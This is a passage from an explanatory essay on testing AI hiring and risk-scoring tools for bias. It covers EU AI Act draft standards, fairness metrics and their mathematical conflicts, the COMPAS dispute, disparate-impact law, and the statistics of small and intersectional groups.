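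- two experienced recruiters will decide who is qualified without seeing the tool's scores, and a third will settle disagreements;
- the tool will pass only if it meets both limits in the bias profile, with 95% confidence;
- testers will log every CV they exclude, with the reason and the applicant's age group.

The last item matters because exclusions can hide a failure. If older applicants more often send scanned documents that the tool cannot read, dropping those files would remove from the test some of the people the tool serves worst.

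A plan also needs to separate controls, which check procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how the system behaves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction when it matches the Act's duties to specific checks, and all seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. A provider could confirm that recruiters can overrule the CV tool without measuring how often they do. A short trial with some deliberately wrong recommendations would provide that measurement.

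According to Napolitano, the bias draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. That is a significant omission. The campaign group Global Witness looked at who saw French job adverts on the live Facebook platform. It found that Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although neither advert targeted a gender. France's equalities regulator ruled in October 2025 that the system was discriminatory, which Meta disputes. The risk management draft does include a clause on temporary tests in the place of use, so the CV provider could run a pilot with one employer before release.

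### Showing that a gap is small enough

Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 49 of the 490 younger applicants (10%) and 59 of the 490 older ones (12%). The observed gap is 2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.10 × 0.90/490 + 0.12 × 0.88/490) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points.

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no gap. Here the observed gap would have to be at least 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points to count as significant. The provider could truthfully report "no significant difference".

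The bias draft reverses the burden of proof, so that the provider has to show that the system is acceptable. One way to apply this rule is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. It assumes that the gap is too large and looks for evidence that it is not. Testers calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound, the largest gap that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

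2 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 5.3 points.

This is above the tolerance of 5, so the tool fails. The observed gap was well within the tolerance, but the test was too small to rule out a gap above it. The tool does meet the 15% ceiling, because the upper bound on its error rate for older applicants is about 14.5%.

The choice of rule makes a large difference, as the chances of each result show when the standard error is 2 points:

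| True gap | Ordinary test finds no significant difference | Upper bound falls within the 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 80% |
| 2 points | 83% | 44% |
| 5 points | 29% | 5% |

The stricter rule would fail some acceptable tools. A tool with no gap would fail one time in five, and a tool with an acceptable gap of 2 points would fail more often than it passed. The provider can reduce this risk by testing more people. With about 600 applicants in each group and the same error rates, the upper bound would fall just below 5 points. Applicants, however, can't enlarge a test that was too small to detect a problem.

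The ordinary test also rewards a provider for collecting less evidence. If the provider tested a quarter as many people, the standard error would double to 4 points, and the test would miss a true gap of 5 points 76% of the time. Under the stricter rule, testing so few people would put the provider at a disadvantage, since even a tool with no gap would pass only 35% of the time. For very small groups, the rule may be almost impossible to satisfy with the data available.

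### Judging the remaining risk

A provider that retests a tool after it fails should use new applicants, decide how many before starting, and keep both results on file. If the provider instead adds applicants a few at a time until the tool passes, each new look at the results is another chance to pass by luck.

The provider could also change the tool, following the Act's order of remedies, which starts with the design and ends with a warning to employers. It might first remove the dates of qualifications from the tool's input and test again. If a gap remains, it could add a recruiter's review of every low-scoring CV, and then check that the reviews recover qualified people.

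The provider then judges each remaining risk against its criterion, and then judges all of them together. The second judgement is easy to neglect, but it matters because several risks can affect the same person even if each is within its own limit. For example, a 58-year-old who writes in her second language and has taken a career break may face all three risks in the bias profile.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

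Deciding how many older applicants a tool may wrongly reject is partly a question of rights. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act hands such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They describe a dilemma that other commentators have also raised. A standards committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer these questions itself, but if it seeks agreement among people with opposing interests, it may never get it. Davis and Schmidt also see clear benefits in standards, which can draw on expertise that legislators lack and give companies legal certainty.

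The scope of the bias draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), DIN's (the German standards institute's) entry for the draft. The phrase does not mention applicants, although the duty to start from the Charter's categories gives them some protection.

Expertise has also been short. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the bias standard, presented an outline in June 2025 that marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed" (Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025). Four months later, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This may have saved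 time, but it left the drafting to fewer people.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21 and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies involved, and under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said what or who they work for. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not know who employed the experts. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person.

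The Commission and the standards bodies have a substantial defence. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national standards bodies, whose members then vote on it. The Commission reviews the result before citing it, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The review has some force, since the Commission has already refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, for the Act's quality management duty. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses have EU-funded representatives on the committee. The unions also coordinate a public newsletter on its work, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The Commission also argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude people who work for AI providers, and much of the necessary knowledge would be lost.

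In its defence, the Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a consultant may count as independent while working for a technology company, and outsiders cannot check this without the information the complainant wants. The argument about lost expertise does not apply to publishing affiliations, which would not exclude anyone from the committee.

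The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission has separately proposed a new law on European standardisation, which legislators could use to write stronger transparency rules. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

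Even if the committee were more open, rejected applicants still wouldn't know the most important number, the tolerance, because the provider sets it. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and that people have no right to know in advance what the provider considered acceptable.

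## Measuring differences between groups

Napolitano's example of two groups of applicants showed that the measures in a bias profile can give conflicting results for the same tool. Making each group ten times larger simplifies the arithmetic. Groups A and B then have 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified in A and 200 in B. In both groups, the CV tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

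| | A: recommended | A: rejected | B: recommended | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 450 | 80 | 720 |
| All | 450 | 550 | 240 | 760 |

The main measures all come from these counts. In the formulas, TP, FP, FN and TN are one group's true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and N is the size of the group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
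|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP)/N | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | TP/(TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP/(FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 89% | 67% |
| Overall error rate | (FP + FN)/N | 15% | 12% |

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the benefit, here a recommendation for interview. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For group B, it is 24/45, or 0.53. Using it protects everyone in the less-selected group, qualified or not. An outsider can calculate it from the decisions alone, so errors in the labels of who was qualified cannot distort it.

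In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US federal agencies set a threshold for this ratio in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, which remains in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's hiring law also relies on impact ratios.

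The CV tool fails this test by a wide margin, but a tool that made no mistakes would have an even lower impact ratio. It would recommend all 500 qualified applicants in group A, all 200 in group B and nobody else, for a ratio of 0.40. A low impact ratio therefore does not show that a tool makes mistakes, but it does give the employer a reason to find out why so few people in group B count as qualified and whether the job requires those qualifications.

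Equal rates across groups would be the wrong goal in some fields. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that doctors have no reason to diagnose an illness equally often in men and women if one sex has it more often.

A tester can compare groups' selection rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as a required licence. Researchers call equal rates within each such set conditional demographic parity. A poorly chosen characteristic can hide harm. If the provider compared only applicants with unbroken work histories, the tool might appear to treat parents equally because the comparison left out most of the parents it harmed.

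### Errors among qualified and unqualified people

The gap in true positive rates is the difference between groups in how often qualified applicants are recommended. Here the gap is zero, a condition researchers call "equal opportunity".

The gap in false positive rates is the difference between groups in how often the system wrongly predicts the outcome for people who lack it. An unqualified applicant who gets an interview by mistake loses little, though the employer wastes time and a better candidate may miss out. The gap deserves more weight in a police face search, where a false positive can send officers to an innocent person's home. "Equalized odds" requires both false positive rates and true positive rates to be equal across groups.

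A perfect tool always satisfies equalized odds, but "perfect" here only means that it agrees with the testers' labels, which may themselves be prejudiced.

Gaps also reveal nothing about the level of error. A tool that wrongly rejected 60% of qualified applicants in both groups would have no gap at all. Worst-group error deals with this by taking the highest error rate found in any group:

worst-group error = max(error rate in A, error rate in B, …).

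Limiting the highest error rate across groups protects whichever group the tool serves worst. In the example, the highest overall error rate is 15%, in group A, although group B gets far fewer recommendations. This is because the tool errs on 20% of qualified people but only 10% of unqualified ones, and a larger share of group A is qualified. A provider who reported only overall error would conclude that the tool disadvantages group A. For hiring, it makes more sense to limit the highest rate of wrongful rejections, which is 20% in both groups. The 15% ceiling in the CV tool's bias profile was a limit of this kind.

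### What a recommendation or a score means

Precision matters most to the person who acts on the output. A recruiter who notices that the tool's recommendations are right less often in group B may start to give those recommendations less weight, which would hurt the 160 qualified people recommended from that group. Equal precision across groups, or "predictive parity", removes this reason for treating the recommendations differently.

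Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or a no, and then the equivalent property is calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a score as well calibrated if it reflects the same likelihood of the outcome in every group:

P(qualified | score s, group A) = P(qualified | score s, group B), for every s.

A stricter version also requires the likelihood to equal the score, so 60% of people who score 60% are qualified. Suppose a second tool scores the same 2,000 applicants and meets the stricter version exactly.

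| Score | Group A: applicants | of whom qualified | Group B: applicants | of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | 160 | 96 | 120 | 72 |
| 10% | 440 | 44 | 830 | 83 |

If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60%, it will interview 456 of the 500 qualified people in group A (91%), but only 117 of the 200 in group B (59%). Precision is also higher for group A (81%) than for group B (69%), because most of the selected people in group A scored 90% and most of those in group B scored 60%. Calibration helps the employer interpret scores correctly, but it does much less for qualified applicants in group B, since 83 of the 200 scored only 10%, presumably because their CVs lack the features that the tool scores highly.

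### Why the measures conflict

These disagreements are a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the qualified share of a group of N people. The tool selects TPR × p × N of the qualified people, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each qualified person selected, it also selects (1 − precision)/precision unqualified ones, so the number of false positives is

TPR × p × N × (1 − precision)/precision.

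Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

A group's false positive rate equals its ratio of actual positives to actual negatives, multiplied by the tool's ratio of false positives to true positives, multiplied by the true positive rate. For group A this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 10%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. Both groups have the same false positive rate and true positive rate, but the tool's precision is 89% in group A and 67% in group B. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision in both, their false positive rates and true positive rates cannot both be equal, unless the tool produces no false positives or correctly flags nobody.

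Suppose the provider wants to raise precision in group B to 89% while still finding 80% of the qualified people. By the identity, the false positive rate must then be 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 2.5%. The tool would recommend 20 unqualified people from group B instead of 80. The selection rate would fall to 18%, and the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.40. Equalizing precision would therefore make the two groups' error rates unequal and put the impact ratio further below the four-fifths threshold.

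Selection rates conflict with error rates as well. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by

(0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21, or 21 percentage points.

The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool recommends qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless.

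Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense;
- people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group;
- people who lack the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A scoring method can meet all three criteria only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Neither is true for the second tool. It gives qualified applicants an average score of 77% in group A and 46% in group B, and unqualified applicants an average of 23% in group A and 14% in group B.

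The reason takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. Under calibration the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If two groups share the same x and y but have different values of p, both equations can hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means every qualified person scores 100% and every unqualified person scores 0%.

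The exception for equal base rates guarantees only that some score satisfies all three conditions. That score may be identical for everyone, in which case it cannot help an employer choose. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a method can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The result applies to human judgement too, so replacing the software with a panel of recruiters would not avoid it.

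A provider could misuse these theorems to excuse any gap it finds. The theorems show that some gap must exist. A tester can use the identity to calculate how large that gap has to be given the other rates, and any excess needs another explanation.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the court mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years.

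| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same for both groups. Other critics, led by Flores, found that the scores were well calibrated by race. Both sides' calculations were correct. This is possible because, as Chouldechova's identity shows, a group's false positive rate depends on its base rate as well as on the score's precision and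 true positive rate for that group. If white defendants had had the same precision and true positive rate as Black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

Some critics said the cut-off was too low and only scores of 8 and above should count. When ProPublica used that cut-off, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk score. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted across the range of cut-offs. She also doubted that such a high cut-off was justified, because estimates of the harm from missing a reoffender range from 2.6 to more than 15 times the harm from a false alarm.

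How much the gap matters depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova analyzes a simple sentencing policy that gives low-risk defendants a minimum penalty and high-risk defendants a maximum. The average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of a high-risk label. If the label adds twelve months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average 12 × 0.214, or about 2.6, more months than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If the label instead brings help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive may even benefit the person.

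I think false positive rates matter more for pretrial detention, because they count the people whom the court might jail needlessly. But there is also a strong argument against equalising these rates. A court would probably need different cut-offs by race, and it would then detain a white defendant while releasing a Black defendant with the same score. Both measures allow some comparable people to be treated differently, and we cannot use statistics to decide which comparison matters more.

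A finding about one trait does not apply to another. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the rating the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's dataset contained too many people who had reoffended, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers precision. If the excess was proportionally the same in both groups, precision falls from 63% and 59% to roughly 54% and 50%. Precision would still be similar for each race, but only about half of the people scored as higher risk would have reoffended within two years.

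### More than two groups or outcomes

Most tests involve more than two groups. The impact ratio extends easily, because every group's rate is compared with the highest one. For other measures, a tester can report the largest gap between any two groups:

largest gap = max |rate in group a − rate in group b|, over all pairs a and b.

Five age bands make ten pairs, and averaging their gaps could hide one large gap among nine small ones. Grazioso and colleagues therefore use the largest gap, and connect this choice to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst off. However, the largest of many estimated gaps tends to be too high, because chance alone will make some pair's results differ, especially when groups are small.

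Extra outcomes cause subtler problems. Suppose the CV tool can invite an applicant to interview, place them on a reserve list or reject them. It correctly invites 80% of the strongest applicants in both groups. In group A, the other 20% go on the reserve list, while in group B they are all rejected. The true positive rates are equal, yet the tool treats the strong applicants it misses much more harshly in group B. To find this, a tester needs the full version of equalized odds, which compares the groups on every combination of true class j and predicted class k:

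P(predicted k | truly j, group a) = P(predicted k | truly j, group b).

A common shortcut is to compare one outcome with all the others merged. Grazioso and colleagues tested how much this hides using Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes. They trained a model to sort people into three classes: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The largest difference between men and women in the share assigned to any class was 32 percentage points. When the researchers merged the last two classes after training, the difference was 5 points. When they merged them before training, it was 2 points.

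Across the experiments, the shortcut understated gaps by up to 40 points, but sometimes it exaggerated them. In a dataset of students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, a model trained to separate enrolled students from everyone else showed a 40-point accuracy gap between groups defined by gender and international status, compared with 24 points for the three-class model.

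Part of the understatement comes from the researchers' method of comparison. Their measure uses the difference for the worst class, so any single class will usually show a smaller one. A tester who made all three one-against-the-rest comparisons on the income data and kept the largest difference would also have found 32 points. The risk of understatement is therefore greatest when a provider runs only one comparison, especially if it can choose which. In the student data, even the largest of the three differences in selection rates was 41 points, below the 48 from the full measure, probably because the worst class changed between rounds of testing.

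Having more outcomes also eases one of the conflicts slightly. With three or more classes, a tool can in principle have both equal selection rates and equal error rates even when base rates differ, but Grazioso and colleagues expect the coincidence this requires to be exceedingly rare in practice. A tool still cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions under the mild conditions they set out.

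### Arbitrary thresholds

No statistical principle makes four-fifths the right threshold. A tool that selects 1% of one group and 0.7% of another fails the rule, although the difference is only three people in a thousand, while a tool that selects 90% and 73% passes with a gap of 17 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts selections or rejections. In the running example, group B's selection rate is 0.53 times group A's, but group A's rejection rate is 0.72 times group B's.

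Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. If an employer selects 10 of 100 men and 7 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a large difference that rests on small numbers, and they may act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference is statistically and practically significant. The agencies issued EEOC's *Questions & Answers* to clarify the Guidelines, which also suggests that employers could not apply the rule by arithmetic alone.

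An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if it only decides which tools get a closer look. Everyone knows it in advance, so a company can't change it after seeing the results. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act's lack of quantified fairness measures creates enough liability risk to deter investment. The paper proposes a public dashboard showing several measures for each tool side by side. This would make it harder to hide a bad result behind a good one, although readers would still have to decide which measure matters. A sensible minimum for a provider is to report each group's rate, the ratio and difference between groups, and a confidence interval, since any one of these can mislead.

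### Equality by making everyone worse off

A provider can close a gap by helping the group that does badly or by harming the group that does well. Philosophers call the second option levelling down. The CV provider could reach an impact ratio of exactly 0.80 by withholding 150 of group A's 450 recommendations at random. About 133 of the people who lost a recommendation would be qualified, and the true positive rate in group A would fall from 80% to 53%. Group B would still get 240 recommendations, so nobody in it would gain. In the extreme case, a tool that rejects everyone has no gap in selection rates or error rates.

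This objection rules out equality as the only criterion, but it is weaker against measuring equality alongside the level of error. The 15% ceiling on wrongful rejections in the bias profile would prevent the random withholding, as would a rule that a repair may not raise any group's error rate without a documented reason. Levelling down is also avoidable in many cases. After the 2017 audit, for example, the face-analysis companies narrowed their gaps mainly by making far fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

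Whether the benefit is scarce affects how serious it is to close a gap between groups by making results worse for one of them. If a hospital's tool detects a disease less well in women, making it worse for men only does harm, because missing a man's diagnosis doesn't help any woman. If an employer has only 300 interview places, every place that group A loses can go to someone in group B. Changing the cut-offs then redistributes a fixed number of places, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is fair.

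### The fit with discrimination law

No group measure is a legal test of discrimination. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Grazioso and colleagues explain that statistics may establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the other side must then disprove it. Courts have no fixed ratio for deciding whether a disadvantage is "particular" or whether it is justified.

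The measures correspond roughly to stages of the legal argument. A gap in selection rates is evidence of a disadvantage. Precision, calibration and error rates are relevant to justification, because an employer can hardly call a tool necessary if it predicts poorly for the group it excludes. EU law covers a disadvantage that a practice *would* cause, so a test before release can supply relevant evidence.

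Repairs can also create legal problems. A provider that used a lower cut-off for group B to equalise true positive rates would be treating individuals differently because of their group. EU law allows such direct discrimination only under express exceptions. Improving the tool's inputs would be safer, for instance by adding evidence of skill that CVs from group B tend to lack.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal statute on job discrimination, has a similar structure. Showing a disparity is only the first step. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening tool should be judged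 on whether it measures what the job requires. She warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

The federal government now rejects the approach behind the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a legal opinion that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the department objects that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works, according to a summary of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*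 (2026).

An employer using the flawless CV tool would have an excellent defence despite the impact ratio of 0.40, because the tool selects exactly the people who can do the job. If a low ratio were enough for liability, the employer could protect itself only by overriding correct decisions, as the government fears. This objection is stronger for real tools, because they make errors and proving that a tool is job-related costs money. Some employers may prefer to adjust their selection rates instead.

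The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. If the four-fifths rule is withdrawn, employers will lose a familiar benchmark, but rejected applicants can still use selection rates as evidence in court, and employers will still need evidence that their tools work.

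## Small groups, overlapping traits and missing demographic data

An employer checking whether a hiring tool works for everyone will usually find plenty of evidence for the largest groups and very little for the smallest. People from small groups are scarce in the records used to train the tool, which can make it less accurate for them. They are just as scarce in the test data, so the provider may never notice the lower accuracy.

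### The arithmetic of small samples

Suppose the test set for the CV tool includes 20 qualified women over 50 who write in a second language, and the tool recommends 16 of them. Its true positive rate for this subgroup is 80%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval breaks down with so few people. If the tool had recommended all 20, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if 20 people had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval does not have this fault:

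The Wilson score interval for a rate p measured on n people is (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If a tool correctly identifies 16 out of 20 qualified women, the 95% confidence interval for its true identification rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so it might miss anywhere from one qualified woman in twelve to two in five. If it identifies all 20, the interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

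Comparing two groups takes far more people. Testers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. To tell a true positive rate of 80% from one of 70% at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² ≈ 290

qualified people. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090. If the subgroup makes up 1% of qualified applicants, a random sample would have to contain 29,000 of them to include 290 from the subgroup. Comparing the subgroup with everyone else helps, because the rate for everyone else is then almost certain, but the subgroup still needs about 165 qualified people.

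*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the "resolution limit" as the point at which the uncertainty about a gap becomes larger than the gap. The interval for a result of 16 out of 20 is 34 points wide, so a 10-point gap would be too small to detect.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many rejections a group needs before chance becomes an implausible explanation. If a tool rejects 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six rejections. If it rejects half, the group needs nine. If it rejects 90%, even ten rejections out of ten could plausibly be due to chance, and the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Tools that reject most applicants, as many hiring tools do, are therefore especially hard to check for small groups.

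### Overlapping traits

Testing one trait at a time keeps the groups large, but it can miss severe discrimination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a population contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves only the Black men and the white women. It approves 50% of men, of women, of Black people and of white people, but rejects every Black woman and every white man.

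Bias against people with a particular combination of traits can arise without anyone intending it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study in which common methods for reducing bias often met their targets for single traits but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

The number of subgroups grows quickly as traits are combined. A tester who crosses sex (2 categories), ethnicity (5), age band (4), first language (3) and disability (2) gets 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 240 subgroups. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly, each subgroup would have about 42 people, not all of them qualified. Real applicants are spread unevenly, so some subgroups would have hundreds of members and others none. Adding groups defined by only some of these traits, such as women over 50 of any ethnicity, brings the total to 1,079.

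Running this many tests also produces false alarms. If the tool treats everyone alike and the tester checks each of the 240 subgroups at the 5% level, about 12 will show a "significant" gap by chance. The two standard corrections both work on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if no real gap exists.

- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup must reach a p-value of about 0.02%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The price is a larger sample, about 770 qualified people per group instead of 290 in the earlier calculation.
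- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k/240 × 10%. The tester finds the last one that falls below its limit, and flags that subgroup and every one before it. On average, no more than about 10% of the flagged subgroups will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways.

Bonferroni suits a formal accusation. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search, in which the tester will check every flagged subgroup again on new people.

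Neither correction helps when the provider has to prove that each gap is within a tolerance, as the European bias draft would require, because even a good tool is then likely to fail for at least one subgroup. If a tool had a 99% chance of passing for each subgroup, its chance of passing for all 240 would be only about 9%, assuming independent results. A provider can't realistically set a formal criterion for every subgroup, but it can set criteria for a short list chosen in advance, based on where it expects harm, and search the remaining subgroups for problems.

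### Oversampling and pooled estimates

The most reliable remedy is to recruit more people from the small groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did through their choice of parliaments. Oversampling distorts the overall average, so testers need to weight the groups back to their real shares. Suppose a subgroup is 2% of applicants but 20% of the test set, and the tool errs on 20% of its members and 5% of everyone else. The raw error rate in the test set is 8%, but the rate among all applicants would be 5.3%.

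Recruiting volunteers costs money, and they may differ from ordinary applicants. Copying existing records is cheaper but adds no evidence, because a file of 300 CVs made from 15 copies each of 20 CVs still covers only 20 people.

When recruitment is impossible, statisticians can pool information across subgroups in a hierarchical model. The model assumes that subgroups differ but are related, and it pulls each subgroup's rate towards the rate for similar ones:

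estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × rate of similar subgroups, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ² measures how much the true rates vary between subgroups, and s² measures how much chance affects this subgroup's observed rate. Suppose the tool finds only 10 of 20 qualified people in a subgroup, similar subgroups average 80%, and true rates typically vary by 5 percentage points. Chance alone can move a rate measured on 20 people by about 11 points, so w is one sixth and the estimate is 75%. If the tool instead finds 250 of 500, chance matters much less and the estimate falls to 55%.

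Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, and they prevent testers from overreacting to a few unlucky cases. But they can hide the harm that intersectional testing is meant to find. If the tool finds only half of the qualified people in that small subgroup, the pooled estimate will still be 75%, because the model moves the subgroup's rate toward the rates of related groups. Providers should therefore report the raw counts next to the pooled rate.

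### Tests that adjust to group size

Ferrara and colleagues propose a bias test that adjusts to the size of the subgroup, whereas many audits apply one fixed limit, such as a gap of 10 percentage points, to groups of every size. The tester counts selected and rejected people inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, the tester calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the difference in selection rates. Otherwise, the tester uses a Bayesian calculation that starts from a neutral assumption, equivalent to adding one imaginary person to each count, and draws thousands of plausible selection rates for people inside and outside the subgroup. The interval is then the middle 95% of the differences between the two sets of rates. With either method, the tester reports a violation only if the interval excludes zero.

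They trained models on the COMPAS and Adult data, repeated the audit on 20 random splits of each dataset, and compared their test with the fixed limit. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed limit flagged a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence of one. For a large group in Adult, the gap was below 10 points, so the fixed limit did not flag it, but the new test did because the sample was large enough to rule out chance.

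The Adult result also shows a weakness in relying on statistical significance. In a big enough sample, a gap of half a point will be significant, but a statistical test can't determine whether it matters. With small groups, readers may wrongly take "no violation found" to mean that the tool is fair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which checks fairness measures on 18 datasets, argues that as groups shrink, measures that combine raw estimates risk becoming meaningless, and those that relax the standard to make estimation possible, morally inadequate.

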